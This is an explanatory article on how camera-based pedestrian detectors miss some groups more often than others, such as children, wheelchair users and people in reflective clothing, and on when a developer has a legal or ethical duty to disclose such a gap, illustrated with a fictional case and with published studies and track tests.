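# Known failures on rare groups and the duty to disclose them

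## What it means to disclose a model's weakness

An AI system can work well on average and still fail one small group of people far more often than others. Here, disclosure means that the system's developer finds such a weakness and tells someone outside the company. The topic draws on two fields that developed separately. Machine-learning researchers have worked out how to test a model on different groups of people, and courts have spent decades deciding what manufacturers must tell the people their products might hurt. Neither researchers nor courts have settled when a test result obliges a developer to disclose a weakness.

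In a fictional case, a company develops a camera-based pedestrian detector and sells it to a carmaker, which will build it into automatic emergency braking, a system that brakes by itself when it detects an imminent collision. Three months before the cars go on sale, an engineer at the company sorts the latest test results by type of pedestrian. The test images show 2,000 people, of whom 20 use wheelchairs. The detector missed 4 of the 20 wheelchair users (20%) and 99 of the other 1,980 people (5%). No accident has happened, and nobody outside the company has seen the results.

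### How a detector finds or misses a person

A detector takes an image and outputs a list of rectangles, called bounding boxes, each with a confidence score for whether it contains a person. The developer picks a cut-off and discards the boxes that score below it. A low cut-off finds more people but produces more false alarms, which make a car brake unnecessarily.

Scoring the detector takes an answer key. The test set is the collection of labelled examples on which the developer scores the finished model, and for this task the labels are boxes that mark where each pedestrian really is. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, a study of eight pedestrian detectors, use the standard matching rule. They divide the area that the detector's box shares with the true box by the total area the two boxes cover together. Above 50%, the person counts as found. Otherwise the person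 is a miss. The miss rate is then

miss rate = 1 − found / (found + missed)

For the wheelchair users that gives 1 − 16/20, or 20%. For everyone else it gives 1 − 1,881/1,980, or 5%. (Li and colleagues, like most researchers in the area, count only people who stand at least 50 pixels tall in the image with little or nothing blocking the view. Miss rates of this kind describe the easier end of the job.)

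The detector missed 103 of all 2,000 people, a rate of 5.15%. If it had done as well on wheelchair users as on the rest, it would have missed one of them instead of four, and the overall rate would have been 5%. The problem raises the overall rate by only 0.15 of a percentage point, so a developer who looks only at that rate won't notice it.

A subgroup is a part of the population that shares some feature, such as age, skin tone, clothing or, in this case, use of a wheelchair. The performance gap is the difference between the system's error rate on the subgroup and its rate on everyone else, here 15 percentage points. One can also express the gap as a ratio, and *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandão, 2019) reports both. The choice matters because a rise from 5% to 20% and a rise from 0.1% to 0.4% are both fourfold, but few people would worry about the second.

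The engineer carried out a disaggregated evaluation, which means reporting a model's results separately for each subgroup as well as on average. Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021) illustrate the need for this with an extreme example in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*. If a test set holds 90 data points from group A and 10 from group B, and a system gets every A right and every B wrong, its accuracy is a respectable-sounding 90%, even though it is useless to group B.

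The usual method is to split the test set by subgroup and compute the statistics for each part separately. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) points out that the parts get small very quickly, even in a test set of moderate size. Suppose a test set has only twenty wheelchair users. If the detector's true miss rate for them were 5%, the same as for others, it would still miss four or more by chance about 1.6% of the time, and three or more about 7.5% of the time. Researchers, including Li and colleagues, conventionally call a difference significant when this probability is below 5%, so three misses would not be significant but one more missed photograph would make the difference significant.

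The engineer's result also calls for caution because the evaluation was exploratory. Barocas and colleagues distinguish exploratory evaluations, which can suggest a problem but not establish it, from confirmatory ones, which start from a stated hypothesis and control for everything else that could affect the result. An engineer who checks thirty subgroups should expect one or two to look bad by chance alone, and the wheelchair users in these images may also have been further away or in worse light. Barocas and colleagues regard most of the well-known disaggregated evaluations as exploratory too. They add that comparatively few come from development teams, and suggest that this may be because teams don't usually publish them. If so, many companies probably have unpublished results like the engineer's.

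### A missed frame is not yet a collision

All of this concerns still images. A car's sensors take many frames a second, and its software doesn't lose track of a pedestrian just because it misses them in one frame.

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, calculated how many frames a detector would have to miss to cause a crash when a car approaches a stopped vehicle at up to 40 km/h. Their detector used laser scans rather than a camera and ran at ten frames a second. It fed a tracker, a component that keeps a record of objects and predicts where they will be, which dropped an object only after nine consecutive misses. Using physics and simulation, they found that, in the worst case, the car then had to stop braking for another five frames before a crash became unavoidable, so a crash required at least 14 missed frames.

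The likelihood of such a run depends on whether misses are independent from frame to frame, which the miss rate doesn't show. Suppose the detector misses a wheelchair user in 20% of frames and each miss is independent. Then the chance of nine misses in a row, starting from any given frame, is 0.2 to the ninth power, or about one in two million. Suppose instead that the detector fails on one particular kind of wheelchair and keeps failing as the car gets closer. Then one wheelchair user in five goes undetected until impact. A test set of unrelated photographs gives a 20% miss rate in both cases. Salay and colleagues make the same distinction for vehicles, where errors due to rain may be independent from frame to frame, while errors due to a reflective surface will recur. Gaps that follow a person's shape or clothing look more like the reflective surface case, which is a reason to take them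 seriously even when they are modest.

In their case study, the detector missed slightly fewer cars in crowded scenes (4.5%) than in ordinary ones (5.2%). But the researchers had only 67 crowded frames to test on, against 1,479 ordinary ones, so after adding a margin for sampling error they had to assume miss rates of 11% in crowded scenes and 6.7% in ordinary ones. With those rates, their formula for 14 or more misses during an approach put the upper limit on the risk about 180 times higher in crowds. Nearly all of the risk they couldn't rule out came from having too little data rather than from a worse measured result.

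Repeated misses cause crashes, at least in simulation. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) describes a run in which the driving software Apollo perceived a pedestrian only 45% of the time during the four seconds before it hit them. Detection rose to 100% about half a second before impact, too late to stop. Ordinary scores can look fine despite such failures. In an example from *EPSM* (2025), a car nears an intersection without detecting the one vehicle that is about to hit it. The F1-score, a common measure that combines misses and false alarms, stays between 0.76 and 0.93, while the paper's proposed safety score falls from 0.74 to 0.04. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) takes a similar approach, weighting missed detections by the hardest braking they would force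 on the car.

So a gap on a test set is evidence of danger but doesn't measure it. Brandão writes that a missed pedestrian will most likely lead to a collision, but later concedes that real accident gaps will probably differ from the ones he measured, because cars capture many images of the same pedestrian and often carry other sensors. The concession seems the better guide. In the fictional case, it means that neither company can work out the danger alone, because the detector company knows about the misses and the carmaker knows about the tracker and the brakes.

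### Fixing, restricting, warning, reporting

Suppose the company comes to believe that the gap is real. It has four options, and it can combine them.

The developer can fix the detector by collecting more images of wheelchair users, retraining and testing again. There is little left to disclose if this succeeds before the cars go on sale, but if the cars are already on the road, drivers keep relying on the old version until they receive the update.

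A developer can respond to a known weakness by restricting the system's use. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, show how this might work for a camera-based detector. They sorted driving images into ten clusters of similar conditions, found two in which the detector was unreliable, and wrote a specification that bars the detector from operating in them. One was a clear night on city streets with poor image visibility. About 87% of their validation images still fell within the permitted conditions, so the restriction was practical. It is harder to see how a developer would do the same for a group of people. A car can measure how dark it is, but it can't switch itself off near a wheelchair user it has failed to detect, so the developer would have to rely on a proxy, for instance by excluding streets near hospitals.

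Disclosure can warn users, as at least one carmaker has done for pedestrian detection. In the 2023 owner's manual for the Leaf, Nissan (2023) lists pedestrians whom the car's emergency braking does not detect, including small ones such as children, people in a sitting position and people in wheelchairs. The list is usefully specific, but it gives no rates and is addressed to the car's owner rather than the pedestrians at risk.

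Disclosure can also mean reporting the gap to an authority. US vehicle law, as published on govinfo, requires a manufacturer to notify the Secretary of Transportation, along with owners, purchasers and dealers, when it learns of a defect and decides in good faith that the defect relates to safety. A manufacturer that knows of a defect but never decides whether it relates to safety may therefore never have to notify anyone.

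Warning and reporting are disclosure in the strict sense. The company could tell a regulator, the carmaker that puts the system to use (the deployer), or the drivers (the users), or it could publish the result for anyone to read. Another possible recipient is the wheelchair user, who is legally a bystander, a person whom a product can injure though they neither bought nor use it. Bystanders have the most at stake and are the hardest to reach, because no sales record identifies them.

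### What the law already provides

A person injured by a product may sue its maker for failure to warn, claiming that the maker gave no adequate warning of a risk and that this caused the injury. The rules differ between jurisdictions, but California's are a reasonable model. *CACI No. 1205. Strict Liability* (2025), a standard jury instruction from the Judicial Council of California, lists the elements. In condensed form, the claimant must prove that the product carried a substantial risk, that the maker knew or could have known of it, that the maker did not adequately warn of it, that the claimant was harmed, and that the lack of warning was a substantial factor in causing the harm. *CACI No. 1222. Negligence* (2025) adds that the claimant must show that a reasonable manufacturer would have given the warning. Strict liability does not require this, and it covers risks that the best science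 of the day had revealed or could have revealed.

That difference could matter to the detector company. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (1991), a shipyard electrician's suit over asbestos, the California Supreme Court imagined a manufacturer whose own tests contradicted other scientists' findings. That manufacturer might reasonably decide not to warn and so escape liability in negligence, but it would have no such leeway under strict liability. Being a bystander doesn't rule out a claim by the wheelchair user, since the authorities behind the negligence instruction extend the duty to people "endangered by its probable use". Causation looks harder to prove, because a maker is not liable if the injury would have happened even with a proper warning, and it's not obvious what a driver who had read one would have done differently.

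A lawsuit also comes after the injury, whereas the engineer found the gap before one, with three months left, and the company needs to know what it owes people now. That depends on which findings a developer must disclose, how certain it must be of them, whom it must tell, and by when. The company has to know whether a 15-point gap among twenty people is enough to require disclosure, or whether it may first test a few hundred more wheelchair users while the release date approaches. The answers also depend on one another. A confidential note to the carmaker can rest on weaker evidence than a notice to every owner, because it does little damage if the gap turns out to be a fluke.

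## Which pedestrians detection systems miss

The fictional engineer had data on only twenty wheelchair users. Published studies cover thousands of pedestrians, but few of them belong to the groups at issue. The best-documented gap is for children, whom camera-based detectors miss much more often than adults. The evidence on skin tone is weaker than its reputation suggests, because a widely reported figure is missing from the revised paper. On a test track, two production cars didn't slow for a dummy wearing reflective strips. There is very little evidence on wheelchair users.

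### Children

*Unveiling the Blind Spots* (Li, Sarro and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of *Bias Behind the Wheel*, tested eight pretrained detectors that anyone can download. Four specialise in pedestrians, and four are general-purpose detectors that also look for objects such as cars and traffic lights. The tests used 8,311 images from cameras mounted on cars, drawn from four datasets: CityPersons, the day and night parts of EuroCity Persons, and BDD100K, which covers American streets at all hours.

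None of the collections recorded age or gender, so two annotators independently labelled the pedestrians by eye, and an arbitrator settled their disagreements. The annotators agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.80 to 0.93 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). They produced 16,070 gender labels and 20,115 age labels, but only 591 of the age labels, about 3%, were for children. Another 3,513 labels, for skin tone, came from an earlier study.

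The table gives the miss rates Li and colleagues found for adults and children, with their difference in percentage points and their ratio.

| Detector | Type | Adults missed | Children missed | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | general | 12.6% | 42.5% | 29.8 | 3.4 |
| RetinaNet | general | 14.4% | 44.3% | 30.0 | 3.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | general | 5.2% | 26.1% | 20.8 | 5.0 |
| Cascade R-CNN | general | 5.1% | 26.6% | 21.4 | 5.2 |
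| ALFNet | pedestrian | 36.6% | 53.5% | 16.9 | 1.5 |
| CSP | pedestrian | 37.7% | 50.4% | 12.7 | 1.3 |
| MGAN | pedestrian | 33.6% | 46.5% | 13.0 | 1.4 |
| PRNet | pedestrian | 44.7% | 61.3% | 16.6 | 1.4 |
| Average | | 23.8% | 43.9% | 20.14 | 1.8 |

Every detector missed children more often than adults. The gap was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and image collection, so the result doesn't depend on one bad detector or one unusual collection.

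The general-purpose detectors have wider gaps but missed fewer children. YOLOX's gap is nearly twice PRNet's, but YOLOX missed 42% of children while PRNet missed 61%. A rule requiring disclosure of any gap above 25 points would apply to YOLOX but not PRNet. A rule based on the ratio would be even worse, since it would single out Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN, the two detectors that found the most children.

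Brandão found the same problem in 2019 with an older generation of detectors. That study tested 33 methods, only two of them deep neural networks, on 589 people in ordinary street photographs, about 41 of whom were children. The 24 best methods all missed children more often than adults, on average 1.4 times as often. The most accurate method had one of the widest gaps. It missed children at almost twice the rate it missed adults, but it still found more children than the second most accurate method did. Brandão concluded that a car company might reasonably choose that method despite the gap. That seems right, and it suggests that a developer who discloses a gap should also disclose the underlying miss rates.

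Li and colleagues attribute the gap for children largely to size. Children take up fewer pixels than adults at the same distance, and detectors are known to be less reliable on small figures. In the researchers' plots of bounding-box sizes, both children and the people every detector missed tended to have small boxes.

That is suggestive, but they didn't compare children with adults who looked equally small, so we can't tell from the study how much of the gap size explains. The cause could determine whether a detector finds a child late or not at all. A child 1.2 metres tall looks as tall in the image at 20 metres as a 1.8-metre adult does at 30. If size were the whole explanation, the detector would still find the child, but 10 metres later, or about nine-tenths of a second at 40 km/h. But Brandão lists other possible causes. Children run, play and bend down to pick things up, and they are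 scarce in training images. A detector that misses a child because of an unfamiliar posture may miss that child at any distance.

The cause also affects the remedy. A sharper camera would help if the detectors missed children because of their size, and more photographs of children would help if the problem was posture. The cause matters less for disclosure, because a carmaker would want to know that the detectors missed these children whatever the reason.

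The same study's results for night and rain call for more caution. In daylight the eight detectors missed 41.3% of children and 18.8% of adults on average, and at night 63.2% and 37.7%. The gap grew from 22.45 to 25.48 points, and Li and colleagues conclude that darkness makes the bias worse. But the main night-time collection contains only 68 children, so each detector's miss rate for children is uncertain by about 11 points either way, and a 3-point change could easily be noise. The ratio of the children's miss rate to the adults' fell from 2.2 to 1.7, because adults became so much harder to detect. In rain, every detector's miss rate for children is a multiple of 5%, as it would be if the sample had just twenty children. It is safer to conclude that darkness makes everyone much harder to detect, and that detectors already miss children more often in daylight.

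### Posture and hidden legs

In a more recent study, *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. Annotations marked 17 points on each pedestrian's body, such as knees, elbows and ankles, and recorded whether each point was hidden. From these annotations, the researchers worked out each person's posture automatically, which let them use a sample nearly ten times as large as that of Li and colleagues.

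In the study, detectors missed people standing with their legs together 6.8 points more often than people whose legs were apart or bent. They missed people with straight arms 4.9 points more often than people with a bent elbow. They also missed people seen from the side 6.3 points more often than people seen from behind, and 3.0 points more often than people seen from the front. The side-view result matters because pedestrians crossing in front of a car are usually side-on to it.

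The researchers then repeated the whole analysis using only figures taller than 110 pixels, about half of the total. Every gap kept its direction, and the averages for posture and viewing angle changed by less than 1.5 points, so size doesn't explain these gaps. The study didn't record age, so it doesn't establish whether size explains the gap for children, but the same check on Li and colleagues' data would largely answer that question.

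With nearly 200,000 people, almost any difference is statistically significant, however trivial. Khoshkdahan and colleagues therefore also report Cohen's h, which measures the size of a difference independently of the number of people. For two miss rates p₁ and p₂,

h = 2 × (arcsin √p₁ − arcsin √p₂)

The result depends on the starting point as well as the gap, so a rise from 5% to 20% gives a larger value than a rise from 40% to 55%. The researchers treat 0.2 and above as a medium to high impact for posture, so their average gaps for legs (0.16) and elbows (0.12) are small. By the same formula, the children's gap in Li and colleagues' averages is about 0.43, and the fictional wheelchair gap is about 0.48. Unlike the researchers, the engineer therefore has to deal with a large difference based on very few people.

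Hidden legs affect detection much more than posture does. Hiding a joint in the lower body raised the miss rate by 21.1 points on average, compared with 12.2 for the upper body and 4.7 for the head. People standing behind parked cars are an obvious example. These findings can't replace tests on wheelchair users. Their chairs may cover part of their legs, which would make them harder to detect, but bent knees made people easier to detect.

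The gaps also depend on the confidence cut-off, which the developer chooses. F2DNet, one of the detectors specialised for pedestrians, missed people with their legs together more often than other people, by 2.9 points at a cut-off of 0.25 and by 10.8 points at 0.75. A developer could accurately report either gap for the same detector, so a disclosure that leaves out the cut-off is close to meaningless.

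### Skin tone and gender

Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, sorted pedestrians in BDD100K into lighter-skinned and darker-skinned groups using the Fitzpatrick scale, which classifies skin by how readily it burns. For most of the images, they had three crowd workers label each pedestrian and kept a label if at least two agreed. They dropped small figures because annotators couldn't label them consistently, and even the same annotator gave different answers on different days.

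The study scored eight models on average precision, which measures how well a detector finds people while avoiding false alarms across the whole range of cut-offs. When a predicted box had to overlap the true one by at least 50%, the usual threshold, the average scores were 92.0% for lighter-skinned people and 91.4% for darker-skinned people. At a stricter 75% threshold, they were 67.1% and 55.9%. The detectors therefore found both groups about equally well but drew less exact boxes around darker-skinned people. This matters because a car needs to know where a person is, but a badly placed box is much less alarming than no box at all.

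The sample was also small, with 100 darker-skinned people and 387 lighter-skinned ones in the images used for scoring. Wilson and colleagues calculate that confirming a 5-point gap would take about 4,000 darker-skinned and 12,000 lighter-skinned people, and they didn't know of any academic driving dataset with that many.

Li and colleagues reused the crowd workers' labels, 2,724 for lighter-skinned people and 789 for darker-skinned people. The first version of their paper, in 2023, reported a miss rate 7.52 percentage points higher for darker-skinned pedestrians than for lighter-skinned ones. Press coverage picked up that figure and kept using it. In the revised results, the detectors missed 30.15% of lighter-skinned people and 29.71% of darker-skinned people, so the miss rate was 0.44 percentage points higher for lighter-skinned people.

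In the early results for dry weather, two of the eight detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, produced nearly all of the average gap between lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people. YOLOX missed 6.5% of lighter-skinned people and 33.7% of darker-skinned people, and RetinaNet missed 8.8% and 33.2%. None of the other six detectors had a gap of more than about 4 points in either direction. In the revised results, YOLOX missed 4.2% and 3.5%, and RetinaNet missed 6.6% and 3.8%, while the gaps for the other six hardly changed.

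It isn't clear why those two changed. Their miss rates for adults overall also fell sharply, from 28% to 10% for YOLOX and from 22% to 12% for RetinaNet. The other two general-purpose detectors improved too, while the pedestrian specialists changed much less. This suggests that the researchers used different versions or settings of the general-purpose detectors the second time (YOLOX alone comes in several sizes). If so, the first figure may have been true of the models they first tested but not of detectors in general. An error in the first analysis could also explain the numbers.

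Either way, the episode is awkward for anyone who wants developers to disclose early. The same researchers corrected the original claim in the same line of work, but the correction didn't spread as widely. Experts get this wrong too. Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite Wilson and colleagues for the claim that detectors do worse on darker-skinned people in low light. But Wilson and colleagues' own detector scored higher on darker-skinned people at night, although there were only 15 of them.

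Li and colleagues found that detectors missed women 1.19 percentage points more often than men, but the difference wasn't significant. Brandão found no significant gender gap either. At night, though, the detectors missed 36.6% of women and 33.2% of men, and the gap was significant for six of the eight. Testing only in daylight would not have revealed this gap. The main night-time collection has well over a thousand people of each gender, so the result is harder to dismiss than the night-time change for children.

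### Reflective clothing on the test track

All of these results concern detectors on their own. Track tests use complete cars, so they also test the tracker, the other sensors and the brakes, but they involve very few cars and only a dummy.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body that insurers fund, ran one such test on three 2023 models, described in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025). The researchers drove each car at 40 km/h towards an adult-sized dummy crossing the road at night, from the near side in some runs and the far side in others. The dummy wore white clothes, plain black clothes, or black clothes with either a reflective running jacket or reflective strips around the limbs and joints. The crosswalk had no added lighting, 10 lux, or the 20 lux that federal guidance recommends. The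 researchers made up to three runs in each condition and stopped early if a car clearly wasn't responding.

There were 167 runs, and the car hit the dummy in 59% of them. The institute published the average reductions in speed in *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025). These are the results with low beams, where 100% means that the car stopped in time:

| Car | Lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
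|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5 | none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |
| Subaru Forester | none | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Subaru Forester | 10 lux | 100% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
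| Subaru Forester | 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed in any lighting for a dummy wearing reflective strips, which are meant to make pedestrians more visible. On an unlit road, the strips made no difference to the Honda, which didn't slow for a dummy in plain black clothing either. At 20 lux, however, the Honda cut its speed by 39% and the Mazda by 84% for the dummy in black, and neither slowed at all when the strips were added.

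The table supports no general rule about reflective clothing. The jacket helped the Mazda on darker roads and hurt it at 20 lux. Under added light, the Honda did best with white clothing, though better at 10 lux than at 20. These differences could be due to chance in a few runs, and Kidd and Spivey did no significance testing. The result for the strips is firmer, since it rests on about a dozen runs per car, and a car that really responded one time in four would fail a dozen times in a row only about 3% of the time. A small sample can be enough to show that a system fails completely, but a developer whose system fails a fifth of the time would need more test subjects to establish that.

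Kidd and Spivey suggest that the cars may have registered the strips as separate pieces instead of one human shape. They left open whether full safety gear would cause less trouble. It might if their explanation is right, because road workers wear their strips on bright fluorescent cloth, while the dummy wore them on black.

They also suspect that manufacturers are designing their systems around the standardised dummies used in tests worldwide. IIHS had previously given the CR-V its "advanced" night-time rating in a test whose dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers. A good official score is therefore weak evidence that a car can avoid hitting people dressed differently. The Forester avoided the dummy in all but one run, which shows that a carmaker could already do much better in 2023.

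*Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), by the US motoring organisation AAA, examined how cars respond to pedestrians in real safety gear. It tested a 2024 Honda Accord and 2025 versions of the Toyota Camry, Chevrolet Malibu and Tesla Model 3, again at 40 km/h with an adult dummy crossing the road. The dummy wore either ordinary clothes or an outfit meeting the ANSI Class 3 standard, a fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective material, which road workers and first responders commonly wear.

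The safety clothing did no harm by day. At night, it improved avoidance in some cars but caused a complete loss of detection in others. So fluorescent cloth doesn't reliably solve the problem, although AAA's four cars were different from the three that IIHS tested, and the two results can't be compared directly. Overall, AAA's cars avoided the dummy in 60% of night runs, a large improvement on its 2019 tests, in which no comparable model avoided it at night.

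AAA also warned the people at risk, which no manufacturer in these tests seems to have done. In the accompanying fact sheet, *Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Evaluation* (2025), it advises pedestrians to take extra care at night "even while wearing high-visibility clothing". The advice doesn't name a car, but a road worker couldn't tell which model was approaching in the dark anyway. Bystanders could still act on the warning, though an outside body had to test four cars on an airfield to produce it.

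There is less test-track evidence on children. In AAA's earlier tests, cars travelling at 20 mph hit a child dummy 89% of the time when it darted out from between two parked cars, AASHTO Journal reported in *AAA Says Pedestrian Detection Systems 'Perform Inconsistently'*. This doesn't show that the systems perform worse for children than for adults, because an adult stepping out from the same place would also have given the car very little time to respond. Measuring the difference would require testing an adult dummy on the same path at the same speed.

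### Wheelchairs, walkers and canes

Neither the IIHS study nor AAA's 2025 tests included a wheelchair user, and Li and colleagues mention disability only as a feature that future datasets should label. Sharma, Hade and Tian built a dataset that does label it, described in *Comparison of Deep Object Detectors on a New Vulnerable Pedestrian Dataset*. They gathered 2,000 public images, mostly from the internet, and marked 5,932 people in them. They put 942 of these people in a "With Disability" category, which covers users of wheelchairs, walkers, scooters, crutches and canes.

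They then trained five detectors on most of the images and tested them on 196 others. All five did best on the disability category. YOLOX, the strongest on this measure, scored 0.68 for the disability category and 0.48 for people the researchers classed as non-vulnerable. Sharma and colleagues suggest that wheelchairs and canes are easy to recognise because they have regular shapes.

The score depends on putting each person in the right category as well as finding them, so the high score for wheelchair users does not rule out the worry that detectors miss them. A detector that spotted an elderly man but labelled him non-vulnerable got no credit, and such mistakes were common. Wheelchair users are easy to categorise because of the wheelchair. Comparing miss rates would be fairer.

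The training matters even more, because people with disabilities made up 16% of everyone marked in this dataset, far more than a car is likely to meet on the street. The result shows that a detector can learn to recognise people with mobility aids when it has enough examples, but not how well it does when it has seen hardly any, as in the fictional company's case. The study weakens one possible excuse, that wheelchair users are inherently hard for a camera to recognise.

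The category is also too broad for the engineer's purposes. A person with a walking cane has much the same outline as any other pedestrian, but a person in a wheelchair is seated, lower and wider. The average across both groups could be good even if detection of wheelchair users is poor.

For cars on sale, the most direct evidence is still the warning in Nissan's Leaf manual. A manufacturer has little reason to exaggerate such a limitation, except perhaps to protect itself in court. But a reader can't tell whether Nissan had measured a failure or was only declining to promise that the system would work.

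### From research detectors to driverless cars

The miss rates in the photograph studies are far too high to apply to a modern car. No carmaker could sell a system that missed 45% of adults at close range in good view, as PRNet did. The specialist detectors missed between 43% and 65% of the pedestrians with skin-tone labels, even though those pedestrians appeared large in the images, probably because the detectors had been trained on other collections and performed poorly on American streets. These studies can only suggest which groups a car's system would miss more often, and even that inference needs some caution.

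Adding radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, should narrow the gaps, particularly at night, but doesn't guarantee it. Driverless cars such as Waymo's carry both, so they may still detect a person whom the camera misses. However, Brandão points out that lidar datasets can be unbalanced too, and a second sensor only helps if the software acts on what it detects. Kidd and Spivey note that two of their three cars had radar as well as cameras, so at least one of the two that did not respond to the reflective strips had it.

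Driverless cars can injure fewer pedestrians overall than human drivers do and still injure more people in a small group. Suppose human drivers injure 1,000 pedestrians over some distance, ten of them wheelchair users, and a driverless fleet injures 300 over the same distance, twenty of them wheelchair users. The fleet has cut pedestrian injuries by 70% but doubled them for wheelchair users. The overall crash record may be nearly decisive for a city deciding whether to allow the cars, but a company that published only the overall rate would leave out the increase for wheelchair users.

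Ordinary emergency braking has a similar weakness, though it involves lighting instead of a group of people. IIHS found that pedestrian braking systems cut pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but made a negligible difference on dark roads, where the danger is greatest. Researchers could find this because they could sort the crashes by lighting. To do the same for wheelchair users, they would need records that note whether the pedestrian was using a wheelchair, and enough such crashes to compare, some of which a warning might have prevented.

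## Why test sets hold too few rare cases

Collections of street images, like crash records, include too few wheelchair users, and only part of the shortage comes from wheelchair users being uncommon. The route chosen for the camera car can miss some of them. Decisions about which labels to allow, which figures to score and which features to record can then remove some of those the camera did pass.

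### From the street to the score

Most pedestrian test sets use images recorded from a car driving around a city. For *CityPersons*, one of the collections that Li and colleagues used, Zhang, Benenson and Schiele (2017) drew boxes around people in 5,000 images from 27 cities in Germany and neighbouring countries. The camera car drove through the centres of large cities such as Frankfurt and Hamburg, so it passed many shoppers but probably few road workers on motorways.

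Two older collections, Caltech and KITTI, each cover one city in one season. Zhang and colleagues counted 1,273 different people in Caltech's training images, 6,336 in KITTI's and 19,654 in those of CityPersons. Suppose, for illustration, that one pedestrian in a thousand uses a wheelchair. Caltech would then have about one wheelchair user, KITTI six and CityPersons twenty.

Where and when images are taken affects the mix of cases as well as the total. In Li and colleagues' counts, children make up 4.9% of the people with age labels in CityPersons, 2.2% in the daytime part of EuroCity Persons and 1.6% in the night-time part. The researchers also wanted to study bad weather, but their images had almost no fog or snow, so they could study only rain, with 277 rainy images against 3,800 dry ones.

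Cordts, Omran and colleagues published the images that CityPersons later reused, with written labelling rules, in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016). Those rules define a "person" as someone who relies mainly on their legs to move, and they class someone in a wheelchair as a "rider", along with motorcyclists, people on horseback and drivers of road-cleaning cars.

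CityPersons then sorts people by posture into pedestrians (83%), riders (10%), sitting people (5%) and people in unusual postures (2%). Its standard score covers only the pedestrians, so missing anyone else doesn't lower a detector's score. A wheelchair user would presumably count as a rider or a sitting person, so a detector could miss every wheelchair user in the collection and still get a perfect score. Zhang and colleagues also left out the three other groups when they trained their own detectors.

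Grouping people by how they move makes sense for software that has to predict their speed. But the fictional engineer could find the four missed wheelchair users only because the company had labelled them as pedestrians and also recorded that they used wheelchairs.

Many datasets put all pedestrians in one class, so wheelchair users may count toward the score but can't be identified separately. *A Comprehensive Crossroad Camera Dataset of Mobility Aid Users* (Mohr, Kirillova and colleagues, 2023) found only one driving dataset with wheelchair labels, nuScenes, and its still-image set, nuImages, has just 35. *X-World* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues) says that people with disabilities are entirely absent from large-scale datasets, but the 35 wheelchairs in nuImages suggest that this is slightly overstated. For most datasets, nobody knows whether wheelchair users are absent or only unlabelled.

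Researchers then discard the hard cases. They usually test on a "reasonable subset", which excludes pedestrians less than 50 pixels tall and, in CityPersons, anyone with more than 35% of their body hidden. Only about 56% of the pedestrians in CityPersons are visible enough to qualify.

The height limit excludes children at shorter distances than adults. If a 1.8-metre adult falls below 50 pixels at 60 metres, a 1.2-metre child does so at 40. If both groups are spread evenly along those 60 metres of road, the score counts all the adults but only two-thirds of the children. The excluded children are the most distant, whom a detector would find hardest. Much the same applies to seated people. The limit has a good reason, since small figures are hard to label. Sharma and colleagues likewise left background pedestrians unlabelled when they couldn't tell which category applied.

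Finally, a person can pass every filter and still be impossible to identify as a rare case because nobody recorded the relevant feature. Li and colleagues had skin-tone labels for only one of their four collections, the American BDD100K. They cite a figure of about 1% for people with dark skin in Germany and noticed very few while labelling the three European collections, so they did not label skin tone there.

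That decision is understandable but may have been a mistake. The three collections have 13,632 people with age labels. If the German figure held throughout, about 136 of them would have dark skin, which is more than the 100 on whom Wilson and colleagues based their scores and enough to reveal a large gap. Without skin-tone labels, a detector could miss every dark-skinned person in the European images and the results would look normal.

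Li and colleagues left out disability for a different reason: it is hard to identify consistently from a car's camera. This is true of hearing loss but much less true of wheelchair use.

### How many people a test needs

Suppose a subgroup makes up 0.1% of pedestrians, and a detector misses 50% of them and 10% of everyone else. The overall miss rate is

0.999 × 10% + 0.001 × 50% = 10.04%

In a test set of 20,000 people, chance alone would typically shift the overall rate by about 0.2 of a percentage point, five times as much as this failure does.

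Splitting the results by subgroup avoids this problem, but only about 20 of the 20,000 pedestrians belong to the subgroup. If the detector misses five of them, the measured miss rate is 25%, but the 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result, runs from roughly 9% to 49%. The detector might be no worse for this subgroup than for everyone else, or nearly five times as bad.

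Li and colleagues' results for rain seem to rest on just twenty children. Cascade R-CNN missed 25% of them, compared with 24% of children in dry weather. A sample this small can't rule out that rain doubles the detector's miss rate for children, even though the two rates are nearly equal.

A detector can find every member of a subgroup in a small test set and still have a high miss rate. If it misses a share p of the subgroup, the chance that it finds all n members of a sample is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Zero misses among 20 people is therefore consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 15%. To lower that limit to 1%, a developer would need to test about 300 people with no misses.

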